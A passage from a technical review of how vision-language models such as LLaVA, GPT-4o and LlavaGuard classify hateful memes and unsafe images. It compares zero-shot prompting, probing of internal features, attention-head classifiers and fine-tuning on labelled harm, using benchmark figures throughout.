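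LLaVA-1.5 provides the clearest evidence about general training because its training data contained no labelled harm. It scored 67% on SafetyPairs, which shows that general training can produce a real but limited ability to apply a written policy. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had also trained for safety, scored four points lower. Safety training evidently doesn't guarantee that a commercial chatbot will label images better, perhaps because much of that training concerns what the chatbot should refuse to do.

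The better results of newer commercial models can't be credited to general training alone, because their developers don't publish the full training data, which may include labelled examples of harm. Comparisons within a model family are more informative. Moving from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy under changing policies by 9.5 points, although the larger model may also have learned more about harm. Letting Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reason before answering raised its accuracy by 7 points without any new training on harm, probably because it made better use of the policy in the prompt. Reasoning also increased the time per image from 0.12 to 13.1 seconds, which would be impractical for a platform that checks millions of pictures a day.

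## Judging hateful memes without training on hate

A meme can be hateful even when its picture and its words are each harmless alone, whereas the harm in a picture of a wound or a weapon is often visible. A model can therefore recognise every object in a meme, read every word and still give the wrong label because it has missed the connection between the picture and the words.

Imagine a meme with a photograph of pigs at a trough and the text "The Norwegians have arrived for dinner." The photograph would suit a children's book, and the sentence could come from a message to the family. Together, they compare people of one nationality to animals. Replacing either the picture or the text makes the meme harmless:

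| Picture | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs at a trough | "The Norwegians have arrived for dinner." | Hateful |
| A family sitting down at a table | "The Norwegians have arrived for dinner." | Not hateful |
| Pigs at a trough | "Feeding time on the farm." | Not hateful |

A classifier that uses only the text must give both memes about Norwegians the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A classifier that uses only the picture has the same problem with the two pig photographs.

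### The Hateful Memes dataset

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook used variants like these to build the test in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020). They started with over a million images from public social media groups and filtered them down to about 46,000 memes, leaving out any with slurs because slurs are hateful without a picture. Annotators then placed the memes' text on similar stock photographs. For each hateful meme, they tried to find a new picture or new text that would make it harmless.

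The finished dataset has 10,000 memes: 8,500 for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The test set has this make-up:

| Type of meme | Share |
|---|---|
| Hateful only in combination | 40% |
| Hateful through the picture or text alone | 10% |
| Harmless variant with a new picture | 20% |
| Harmless variant with a new text | 20% |
| Other harmless memes | 10% |

Kiela and colleagues define hate as an attack on people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. Attacks include comparing people to animals, calling them inferior and demanding their exclusion. Insulting a celebrity for reasons unrelated to these characteristics doesn't count as hate, and neither does attacking a terrorist group.

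A separate group of trained annotators labelled the test memes with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The best classifier that Kiela and colleagues trained on the labelled memes reached 69.5%. A classifier trained only on the pictures reached 52.7%, and one trained only on the text reached 62.8%, so the wording still gives some clues despite the harmless variants.

The labels mainly cover attacks on identity. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, relabelled 2,030 of the memes in more detail. More than 90% of the memes they considered racist or intolerant of a religion were originally labelled "hateful", compared with only 35% of those they considered politically intolerant. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise other kinds of abuse.

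### The 2023 test of LLaVA

Van and Wu (2023), in *Detecting and Correcting Hate Speech in Multimodal Memes*, tested a LLaVA model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. Their prompt defined hate and stated that a meme is hateful if its picture, its text or the combination of the two is hateful. In the same prompt, they instructed the model to explain the picture, explain the text, choose a label and estimate the probability that the meme was hateful. They ran the prompt five times per meme and took the majority label.

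The model reached an accuracy of 63.0% and an AUROC of 0.658 on the 1,000 test memes. Van and Wu concluded that LLaVA was effective at this task without training on it. They pointed out that Flamingo, an earlier vision-language model, had an AUROC of 0.570, or 0.635 after it was shown 32 examples.

The result is clearly better than guessing, but it closes little more than a third of the gap between guessing and human accuracy. It is almost the same as the result from the classifier trained only on text. LLaVA's AUROC is only slightly above the 0.633 that CLIP alone achieved without training on labelled memes.

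Van and Wu reported that LLaVA was more accurate than nine of eleven trained classifiers from 2020. However, the scores they used for those classifiers were lower than the scores in Kiela and colleagues' paper. Using Kiela and colleagues' scores, LLaVA is more accurate than five of the eleven.

They also tested LLaVA on a second set of 2,000 memes, where it was 62.2% accurate. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), this set includes harmless variants chosen because an earlier model had misclassified them. A picture-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.546 on the set, close to random, but was still 60.3% accurate. Most of the memes are therefore probably harmless, and LLaVA may have done little better than a classifier that always answers "not hateful".

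### Five models on four datasets

A larger study, *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection* (Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024), reached a more negative conclusion. It tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, two versions of InstructBLIP, and IDEFICS, another open vision-language model. The test memes were 500 from the Hateful Memes validation set, 1,000 from a dataset about misogyny, 354 about COVID-19 and 355 about US politics.

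Each model received eight prompts. These contained a plain request, definitions of the labels, the meme's text typed out, or both additions, and asked either for the label alone or for a label with a short explanation. The table shows each model's accuracy with the prompt that gave it the best average macro F1:

| Model | Hateful Memes | Misogyny | COVID-19 | US politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 58.6% | 67.6% | 58.6% | 56.1% |
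| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 60.0% | 63.6% | 60.5% | 54.1% |
| IDEFICS 9B | 58.0% | 53.2% | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| InstructBLIP, Flan-T5 | 50.2% | 59.9% | 65.0% | 51.3% |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna | 50.1% | 48.4% | 65.4% | 48.5% |
| Always choosing the harmless label | 50.0% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 51.3% |

The larger LLaVA had the best average macro F1, at 62.0, but on the COVID-19 memes it was less accurate than always answering "not harmful" would have been. InstructBLIP often failed to give a usable label. Rizwan and colleagues chose the best prompts from the same results, so the scores are probably slightly higher than they would be on new memes.

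### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies disagree more in their conclusions than in their measurements. With 1,000 memes, Van and Wu's 63.0% has a margin of error of about three points either way. With 500 memes, Rizwan and colleagues' scores of 58.6% and 60.0% have a margin of more than four. Chance could account for the whole difference, although the methods also differed in several ways:

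| | Van and Wu | Rizwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA model | Built on Llama-2-Chat 13B | LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, compressed to save memory |
| Memes | 1,000 from the test set | 500 from the validation set |
| Prompt | One long prompt with step-by-step instructions | Eight shorter prompts |
| Answer | Majority of five | Single answer |
| Main comparison | Older classifiers and Flamingo | Other prompts, models and datasets |

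The majority vote removes some of the randomness in a model's answers, so it may have raised Van and Wu's score. It also takes longer, since they report about 7.9 seconds per answer, or roughly 40 seconds for five.

The last row of the table matters most. Van and Wu found that a chatbot not trained on hateful memes could compete with the weaker of the older specialised systems. Rizwan and colleagues looked for a prompt that worked reliably across models and datasets and did not find one.

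### Which memes LLaVA gets wrong

Rizwan and colleagues examined 202 errors the larger LLaVA made on the Hateful Memes dataset. Many of the hateful memes it missed showed cheerful women with text about sandwiches or dishwashing, where the insult depends on a stereotype that neither the image nor the text states. Many of its false alarms showed people and animals together or contained swear words. The model seems to have reacted to suspicious parts of a meme without connecting them.

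To find which parts of a meme led to a wrong label, the researchers covered between five and twelve regions of each meme, one at a time, and asked the model again. If covering a region corrected the label, they treated that region as a source of confusion. But they used a setting that makes answers fairly random, so a label could change by chance over that many attempts. Repeating the question with nothing covered would have shown how often labels change by chance.

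Some of LLaVA's apparent errors may be mistakes in the dataset's labels. When covering parts of a meme never changed LLaVA's "hateful" label, the researchers often agreed with that label rather than the dataset's.

### How the prompt changes the score

The eight prompts produced very different results on the same 500 Hateful Memes:

| Added to the request | 13B, label only | 13B, with explanation | 7B, label only | 7B, with explanation |
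|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.0% | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| Definitions | 58.0% | 50.5% | 52.8% | 55.0% |
| Meme's text | 54.8% | 57.5% | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Definitions and text | 58.6% | 49.7% | 55.6% | 60.0% |

With the plain request, the smaller LLaVA gave the same answer to every meme, as its macro F1 of 33.3 shows. The same model reached 60.0% when the prompt included the definitions and the text and asked for an explanation. A researcher who tried only the plain request would have concluded that the model could not judge hateful memes.

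Adding definitions raised the larger model's accuracy by two points when it gave only a label, but lowered its accuracy by six points when it also had to explain its answer. With 500 memes, the gain could be due to chance, but the drop probably isn't. When the model was given definitions and had to explain its answer, its macro F1 was 36.9, so it must have given nearly all the memes the same label.

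The COVID-19 memes show how this can happen. The published AUROC appears to be calculated from the labels alone, which makes it equal to balanced accuracy. Together with the ordinary accuracy, it gives the approximate share of memes that the larger LLaVA flagged when it had to explain its answer:

| Prompt | Harmful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without definitions | 17% | 23% |
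| With definitions | 88% | 81% |

This dataset's definition of "harmful" is broad and includes emotional disturbance and damage to someone's public image. Adding the definition made the model flag almost everything, but hardly improved its ability to tell harmful memes from harmless ones.

A definition can also have the opposite effect. In *YYama @ Multimodal Hate Speech Event Detection 2024*, Yamagishi (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 13B on 443 images with text about the Russia-Ukraine war. The basic question was "Does this image have a hateful meaning?"

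| Added to the question | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.758 | 75.8% |
| Background about the war | 0.737 | 74.3% |
| Definition of "hateful" | 0.697 | 70.0% |
| Definition of "non-hateful" | 0.595 | 61.4% |
| Both definitions | 0.689 | 69.5% |

The definition of "non-hateful" cut the share of images that LLaVA classified as hateful from 49.7% to 23.7%. By contrast, F1 stayed between 0.743 and 0.759 after small changes to the wording of the basic question, such as replacing "image" with "picture".

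LLaVA did much better on the war images than on Hateful Memes, probably because they are easier to classify. A classifier trained only on their text reached an F1 of 0.769, so the picture adds little. The dataset also wasn't built around matched harmless variants, as Hateful Memes was.

### Definition-guided prompts

Van and Wu returned to the subject in 2025. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, they recommend a "definition-guided" prompt with three parts:

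1. A definition of hate, which closely follows the dataset's own but adds "evoking pain from historical figures".
2. The rule that a meme is hateful if the picture, the text or the combination is.
3. A request for a short explanation, a label and a probability.

GPT-4o scored 75.5% and Gemini Pro Vision scored 66.1% on the 1,000 test memes with this prompt. LLaVA's scores are the same as those from 2023, so they are not a second measurement.

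Van and Wu credit the prompt with a large improvement over simpler ones, but their scores for simple prompts come from Flamingo and OpenFlamingo, which are older models. They show one meme that GPT-4o misjudged when asked a simple question, but don't report its accuracy with that question on the whole test set. GPT-4o may have done better because of the prompt or because it is a stronger model. Rizwan and colleagues compared prompts on the same model, as did Yamagishi, and their results show that a definition can help or hurt.

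### Missing knowledge or an unclear question

When a definition does help, it is most likely because the original question was unclear. People use "hateful" for many things that Kiela and colleagues exclude, such as a personal insult to a politician. A model may interpret such a meme correctly and still label it differently from the dataset.

A definition can't supply missing knowledge about the meme. Under the definition, comparing people to animals is an attack, but this would help with the pig meme only if the model had already detected the comparison between the pigs and the Norwegians. Nor would it help with a joke about sandwiches if the model hadn't learned the stereotype behind it.

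Accuracy can also rise because the model answers "hateful" more or less often. If a model calls nearly every meme harmless, any added text that makes it answer "hateful" more often may raise its accuracy on a balanced test, even if the text explains nothing about the meme.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one model four versions of the prompt: a plain question, a definition, a relevant fact such as the stereotype behind the joke, and unrelated text of the same length. They could then compare AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. If only the fact raised AUROC, that would suggest the model lacked the knowledge or had failed to use it. An increase with only the definition would suggest that the question was unclear.

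### Results with newer models

Newer models do better on Hateful Memes without further training. Herrmann and colleagues report 80% accuracy for GPT-5.1, compared with 68% for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a LLaVA-1.6 model built on Mistral 7B. About 35% of the memes in this test were hateful, so always answering "neutral" would be about 65% accurate. The two open models were barely more accurate than that, but their weighted F1 was 0.68, against about 0.51 for always answering "neutral", so they had some skill.

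GPT-5.1 missed 17% of the hateful memes and flagged 22% of the neutral ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 80.5%. This is about four points below the human score, though the people and the model labelled different samples. Newer commercial models are available, so the gap may now be smaller.

Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, tested several models on the original test set and on new memes. They made the new memes from 500 templates, each adapted to ten groups of people, and designed them around 25 techniques that models often misjudge. These include sarcasm, disguised spelling and harmless posts that argue against hate. The first two columns of scores are for the original memes:

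| Model, without fine-tuning | Accuracy, original | Macro F1, original | Accuracy, new | Macro F1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 74.2% | 73.6 | 58.4% | 50.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2% | 70.0 | 56.6% | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.6% | 68.3 | 54.8% | 46.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.3% | 64.9 | 56.7% | 46.8 |
| Pixtral 12B | 61.4% | 58.7 | 65.4% | 41.5 |
| Always answering "hateful" | 49.0% | 32.9 | 66.7% | 40.0 |

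On the new memes, every model was less accurate than a baseline that always answers "hateful". Random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 49. Pixtral had the highest accuracy only because it labelled nearly everything hateful.

### Whether models have seen the test memes

Hateful Memes has been public since 2020, and anyone can download it from Kaggle. A model's training data could therefore include the memes, and perhaps their labels, if it was gathered from the web on a large scale. The data could also include the text from other sources, because Kiela and colleagues took it from memes already circulating.

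LLaVA-1.5 probably didn't train on the meme dataset, since its ten sources of visual instructions don't include it. LLaVA-OneVision trained on 8,500 of the memes. OpenAI doesn't publish the training data of GPT-5.1 or GPT-5-mini, so nobody outside the company can rule out that they trained on the memes too.

If models had memorised the original memes, we would expect their scores to drop on the new ones, but the drop doesn't prove that they did. Bhaskar and colleagues chose techniques that are difficult for models, so even a model that had never been trained on the originals would probably score lower on the new memes.

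They also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the labelled training memes, which raised its accuracy on the original test set from 68.6% to 74.8%. This suggests how much exposure could help. Accidental exposure to the training memes would probably add less, but exposure to the test memes and their labels could add more.

A better check would be to test a model on new memes created after its training ended, using Kiela and colleagues' original method and the same mix of types. If the model did equally well on old and new memes, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation for its score. Researchers could also remove the text from an original meme and ask the model to supply it. An exact match on an unusual sentence would be strong evidence that the meme was in the training data.

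## Whether the model holds information that its answers leave out

When LLaVA calls a hateful meme harmless, the relevant information may be missing from its internal features, or it may be there without affecting the answer. The first problem calls for a better encoder or more training, while the second might need only a different way of getting the label out of the model. Ordinary image classification is a good task for studying the difference because its labels depend less on opinion than labels for harm do, and researchers can compare LLaVA with its own encoder.

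### LLaVA against its own encoder

Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, tested ten vision-language models on four datasets. An answer counted as correct if it contained the name of the right class. The table compares LLaVA-1.5 7B with the CLIP network that serves as its encoder:

| Dataset | Classes | LLaVA-1.5, no list of classes | LLaVA-1.5, list in the prompt | CLIP |
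|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 22.8% | List too long | 74.8% |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 5.9% | 10.2% | 76.0% |
| StanfordCars | 196 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Caltech101 | 101 | 47.1% | 62.1% | 95.8% |

The form of the answers explains part of the gap. LLaVA scored zero on cars because it never wrote a complete class name. The researchers calculated the probability that LLaVA gives to each name, adjusted it for how likely the name is without the picture, and took the highest-scoring name as the answer. Accuracy on cars rose to 48.8%. On ImageNet it reached 47.6%, still 27 points below CLIP.

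LLaVA also trails CLIP by less when it has fewer options. On ImageNet, it was 46 points behind with 100 candidate classes but only 6 points behind with two. The published error ratio implies that LLaVA chose correctly between two classes about 94% of the time. A judgement of harm also has two labels, so a long list of options can't explain LLaVA's mistakes there. But two random ImageNet classes are usually much easier to tell apart than a hateful meme and its harmless variant.

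### Reading the features with a probe

To find out whether LLaVA loses the information on the way to its answer, the researchers trained a probe. This is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal features as input while the model's own weights stay fixed. In the notation of Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, f_l(x) is the model's representation of input x at layer l, and the probe g predicts a property z from it:

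g : f_l(x) → z

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. It can do little processing of its own, so high accuracy on new images means the features already separate the classes well.

Zhang and colleagues averaged the vectors in LLaVA's last layer over all image and text tokens. They trained the probe on each dataset's labelled training images and tested it on others:

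| Method | ImageNet | Flowers102 | StanfordCars | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, most probable class name | 47.6% | 26.8% | 48.8% | 85.6% |
| Probe on LLaVA's last layer | 77.1% | 96.2% | 82.8% | 97.3% |
| Probe on CLIP's features | 85.2% | 98.6% | 91.5% | 97.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 after training its connector on the dataset | 85.7% | 97.6% | 90.4% | 97.5% |

Most of the information that CLIP extracts is still present in LLaVA's last layer. The 30-point difference between the ImageNet probe and LLaVA's answers overstates how much of this information the answers leave out, because the probe was trained on more than a million labelled ImageNet pictures and LLaVA answered without that training. The 8-point difference between the two probes is a better guide to how much information becomes harder to read inside LLaVA.

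A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Belinkov describes a control for this, in which researchers train a second probe on random labels and calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 80% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 10 points, and much of its success may come from memorising. Linear probes tend to be more selective than complex ones.

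### What added training data repaired

LLaVA's accuracy on a class depended heavily on how often its training data mentioned that class. It correctly named 82.7% of pictures from ImageNet classes with more than 10,000 mentions, but only 3.0% from classes with fewer than ten. CLIP's accuracy was unrelated to these counts, so CLIP could evidently recognise the rare classes that LLaVA had not learned to name.

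Training on labelled pictures closed the gap (last row of the table). Vicuna's weights stayed fixed in this experiment, so it must already have been able to write the class names. The connector learned to produce visual tokens that led Vicuna to the right name. Training on captions that mentioned the class worked almost as well as training on plain labels, reaching 92.0% on flowers and 85.4% on cars.

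The repair also helped with questions that depend on recognising an object, such as which region the animal in a picture comes from. When Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA on ImageNet together with its usual instruction data, accuracy on 2,000 such questions rose by 11.8 points to 49.8%. Training on ImageNet alone lowered it to 30.6%. The original LLaVA scored only 55.9% even when the prompt named the object, so it also lacked knowledge about many of the objects.

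LLaVA-1.5's training data contains no labelled harm, so the model may similarly lack a link between its features and the word "unsafe". The comparison with flowers works better for knives than for hate, because knives look alike, as flowers of one kind do, while hateful memes may have nothing visible in common.

Some of the gap between LLaVA and its encoder comes from how researchers measure it. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision on 31,250 ImageNet pictures. In 27% of cases, the model gave an answer that was not on the prompt's list of class names. Under strict scoring, its accuracy was 43.4%, while a SigLIP model with the same input resolution as its encoder reached 82.4%. The researchers then removed the list, matched each free answer to the nearest class name and corrected errors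 in the dataset's labels. The scores rose to 70.6% and 86.5%, narrowing the gap from 39 points to 16.

### Where the information stops

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained probes at three points in LLaVA-1.5 7B and compared the probes with the model's written answers. They also trained control probes on shuffled labels.

| Task | Encoder | Connector | Backbone output | Written answer |
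|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Counting up to four | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Relative position | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

The scores for breeds and species seem to contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose probe on the last layer did well even on types of flower. The most likely explanation is that the two groups probed different tokens. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the input, which consists mostly of visual tokens, while Chandhok and colleagues averaged over the backbone's output tokens. If the output tokens mainly represent the answer, a probe on them would repeat the answer's mistakes, which would explain why its scores are close to those of the written answers. Information about a dog's breed could then remain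 in the visual tokens without reaching the tokens that determine the answer.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. On six visual tasks, probes of the visual features were about as accurate at every layer of the language model as at the encoder, but the models' answers were often near chance. *Sophon* (2026) reports a similar gap for spatial reasoning in newer open models, which answered only 35–55% of its questions correctly.

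The last row of the table shows that a low probe score doesn't prove information is missing. LLaVA answered 63.0% of the questions about position correctly, although the probe on its encoder reached only 50.2%. Without the picture, Vicuna scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give. LLaVA sees the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's features must contain more about position than the probe found. Chandhok and colleagues averaged the features over all patches, which probably removed much of the information about where things were.

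### Present but unused

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov notes that researchers train the probe and the model separately, so the probe's success establishes only a correlation. In one study he describes, probes could predict a property even from models trained on a task that didn't require it.

A probe for harm may also have learned something other than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on text models to separate malicious from ordinary requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on requests from the datasets used in training, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. On malicious requests from another dataset, a Llama 3.1 8B probe detected as few as 7.5%. When the researchers made malicious requests harmless but kept their structure, for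 example by changing "bomb" to "bread", the probes still flagged 63–92% of them as malicious.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did this with their pairs of safe and unsafe scenes. They copied internal vectors from the model's processing of the safe scene into its processing of the unsafe one and measured

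recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) ÷ (P_safe − P_unsafe)

where each P is the probability of answering that the scene is safe. If P is 0.9 for the safe scene, 0.1 for the unsafe one and 0.7 after copying, recovery is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. Copying the visual tokens of the edited region in early layers gave an average recovery of 0.34–0.57. Copying the same number of visual tokens from elsewhere gave at most 0.02, so the models do use what the edited region shows.

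The same method helps explain the hazards that models recognised but judged safe. In 59 pairs, a model correctly answered a factual question about the hazard but called both scenes safe. The visual tokens in the edited region differed between the two scenes as much as in pairs the model judged correctly. The vectors for the text after the image changed only 9–20% as much, compared with 75–85% when the question was factual. Increasing this text's attention to the relevant visual tokens corrected the judgement in 32 of the 59 pairs. The model had the information and could use it, but didn't use it enough when answering the safety question.

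A probe might not have caught these errors. When the researchers trained one on the final token, it predicted the model's own verdict, even when that verdict was wrong. They tested newer models than LLaVA, so their results don't show how LLaVA processes a hateful meme.

Sometimes a probe outperforms the model's answers only because the threshold for turning the model's scores into answers is badly placed. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that a gap which disappears after adjusting those scores is not evidence of a deeper failure. *The First to Know* (2024) found usable information in the scores for the first word of LLaVA's answer. In one example, a linear classifier on those scores correctly classified a question as unanswerable from the picture, while LLaVA made up an answer.

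### Choosing attention heads with a few examples

A model's features can also serve directly as a classifier. Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, developed a method called sparse attention vectors, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each layer of a language model runs attention several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and every head produces its own vector for each token. The method looks for the few heads whose vectors best separate the labels:

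1. Give the model about 20 labelled examples of each class and record every head's vector h at the last token of the input.
2. For each head, average the vectors of each class c to get a typical vector, μ_c.
3. Classify the labelled examples with each head separately, choosing the class whose μ_c is most similar to h, and keep the 20 heads that get the most examples right.
4. For a new case, let each of these heads choose a class in the same way and take the majority vote.

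The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

similarity(h, μ_c) = (h · μ_c) ÷ (‖h‖ ‖μ_c‖)

Suppose a head's vectors had only two numbers, with averages of (0.8, 0.6) for harmful examples and (0.6, −0.8) for harmless ones. A new case with the vector (1, 0.2) has similarities of 0.90 and 0.43, so this head votes "harmful". If 13 of the 20 heads do the same, the final label is "harmful".

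With hundreds of heads and only 40 examples, some heads will do well by luck, especially as the same examples also determine the averages. The vote reduces the effect of a few badly chosen heads, and the final test uses new cases. The method also tolerates some wrong labels, which is useful for harm because annotators often disagree about it. On a test of whether a statement about a picture is invented, it scored 81.9% when 5 of each class's 20 examples were mislabelled and 50.3% when 10 were.

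### VLGuard as a classification test

Mitra and colleagues also applied the method to VLGuard, the safety dataset that Zong and colleagues built to train models to refuse. They turned it into a classification task with the prompt "Is the image and instruction harmful?" and asked for "Yes" or "No". LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, had the same number of labelled examples as the sparse attention vectors:

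| Method | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answer | 31.4% | 26.9% |
| Four labelled examples in the prompt | 35.0% | 52.9% |
| LoRA | 90.0% | 87.7% |
| Sparse attention vectors | 94.3% | 96.0% |

The 63-point rise for LLaVA-OneVision doesn't measure hidden knowledge, because the zero-shot score of 31.4% is suspiciously low. The test set has 558 safe and 442 unsafe images, so if each counts once, always answering "No" would score 55.8% and always answering "Yes" 44.2%. A model that knew nothing about harm should score between those figures. The lower score suggests that many answers were in an unusable form or that the model's "Yes" and "No" didn't match the intended labels. The labelled examples would fix either problem without adding or revealing any knowledge of harm.

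The comparison with LoRA is more informative. With only 20 examples per label, reading the model's existing features worked slightly better than changing the model with LoRA, so those features must already have separated the dataset's two classes well. LoRA might do as well with more examples.

Each VLGuard item pairs an image with an instruction, so the 94.3% accuracy is for judging the two together. Mitra and colleagues counted an unsafe image as harmful whether its instruction was safe or unsafe. Their list of pairings omits safe images with unsafe instructions, although they mention that the dataset contains them. GPT-4 wrote the instructions, and their wording alone might reveal many of the labels. A classifier given only the instructions would show how much the image adds. LLaVA-OneVision had also trained on 8,500 labelled hateful memes, so some of the separation may come from that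 training.

### A detector in the vision encoder

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*, built a detector, SafeCLIP, from a feature that LLaVA normally discards. Besides the patch features, CLIP's image network produces a single summary vector, which CLIP compares with text. SafeCLIP compares this vector with five descriptions of each of eight categories: neutral, pornography, blood, guns, insulting gestures, knives, alcohol and cigarettes. It converts the similarities s into probabilities:

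p(c) = exp(100 · s_c) ÷ Σₖ exp(100 · s_k)

The factor of 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. If the similarity is 0.25 for guns, 0.23 for neutral and much lower for the rest, the probability of guns is about 88%. SafeCLIP averages the results over the five descriptions and flags the image if any category other than neutral exceeds 60%.

The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe about 16,000 images from the seven toxic categories. When SafeCLIP flagged an image, the software added an instruction to check for harmful content and refuse if there was any. GPT-4o then judged whether the reply was toxic. LLaVA-1.5 alone avoided a toxic reply for at most 3.2% of the images in any category. With SafeCLIP, it avoided one for 66.9% of the images on average, and the false-positive rate on neutral images was 3.2%. With LLaVAGuard as the detector, the average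 was 49.2% and the false-positive rate was 3.4%. SafeCLIP added about 7% to the processing time for neutral images.

The 66.9% counts successes, which usually required both a flag from SafeCLIP and a refusal from LLaVA, so SafeCLIP may have detected more of the images. But most of SafeCLIP's categories are kinds of object, and a knife counts as toxic whether it is in a kitchen or at someone's throat. The test therefore measures how well SafeCLIP recognises what is in a picture more than how well it applies a safety policy.

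### What to credit to visual instruction tuning

Visual instruction tuning contributes nothing to SafeCLIP's detection, which uses the summary vector from LLaVA-1.5's frozen CLIP encoder. That vector never passes through the connector or the language model backbone, so CLIP alone could flag the same images.

The source of the features inside LLaVA's backbone is harder to identify. Later layers can't recover details that the encoder missed, but they can make the available information easier to read, for example by combining a meme's picture with its words and with what the backbone learned from its earlier training on text.

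In Mitra and colleagues' other tests, the parts of LLaVA-OneVision beyond SigLIP helped on some tasks but not others. On satellite photographs, a similar method using only SigLIP's features scored 88.2% and sparse attention vectors scored 86.7%, so the rest of the model did not improve accuracy. On the test of invented statements, which requires comparing a text with a picture, joining SigLIP's image and text features gave 48.6%, against 80.8% for sparse attention vectors. This gain can't be credited to visual instruction tuning alone, because the backbone's text training may have supplied much of it. Separating the two effects would require running the same classifier on the same backbone before and after visual instruction tuning.

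Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that CLIP's features normally give the backbone semantic information it can use directly. When the researchers limited how much context those features contained, the backbone largely made up for the loss. A backbone that seems to contribute little with an easy picture may therefore contribute more when the encoder's features are poor.

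## What training on labelled harmful content adds

A vision-language model's features can contain signs of harm that don't affect its answers. Training on labelled examples can make the answers reflect those signs. It can also teach the model to recognise things it used to miss, or merely make it answer "unsafe" more often. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that the model's judgement has improved.

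### LlavaGuard's training data

Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) provide the closest before-and-after comparison for LLaVA in *LlavaGuard*. They took the finished LLaVA-OneVision models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and trained them further on images labelled for safety.

Their policy covers nine categories: hate and harassment, violence and cruelty, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons and substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters and emergencies. Each has exceptions. The weapons and substance abuse category, for example, forbids promoting alcohol but allows weapons in a legal and safe setting.

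The images came from SMID, a research collection of morally charged pictures, and from web searches, which filled gaps in categories such as sexual content. People gave each image a category and a rating. A LLaVA model with 34 billion parameters then received each image's labels and wrote a rationale for them. When a model wrote rationales without the labels, it often ignored the policy.

LlavaGuard learned to produce the rating first, then the category and the rationale. Because a language model generates text in order, the rationale can't change the rating in the same answer.

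The researchers also altered the policy for some images:

| Change to the policy | Correct label for an unsafe image |
|---|---|
| Exempt the category that the image violates | Changes to "safe" |
| Exempt up to three other categories | Stays "unsafe" |

A picture that glorifies self-injury counts as safe if the policy exempts self-harm, but it is still unsafe if the policy exempts nudity instead. Without training examples where the exemption doesn't apply to the picture, a model could learn to answer "safe" whenever the policy mentions an exemption.

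The dataset has 5,466 samples, 3,242 safe and 2,224 unsafe. The researchers used 4,571 for training and 824 for testing, with no test images in the training set. Training took less than four hours on five A100 processors.

### Before and after

Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy from 60.81% to 90.84% and its recall from 29.17% to 91.39%. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published figures:

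| Model | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe images flagged | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 52.0% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 60.8% | 29.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 56.0% | 10.2% |
| LlavaGuard 0.5B | 88.7% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 90.8% | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The larger model's recall tripled, while its false-alarm rate rose by only two percentage points. If training had just made the model more likely to answer "unsafe", false alarms would normally have risen more, so it must also have made the model better at telling safe content from unsafe.

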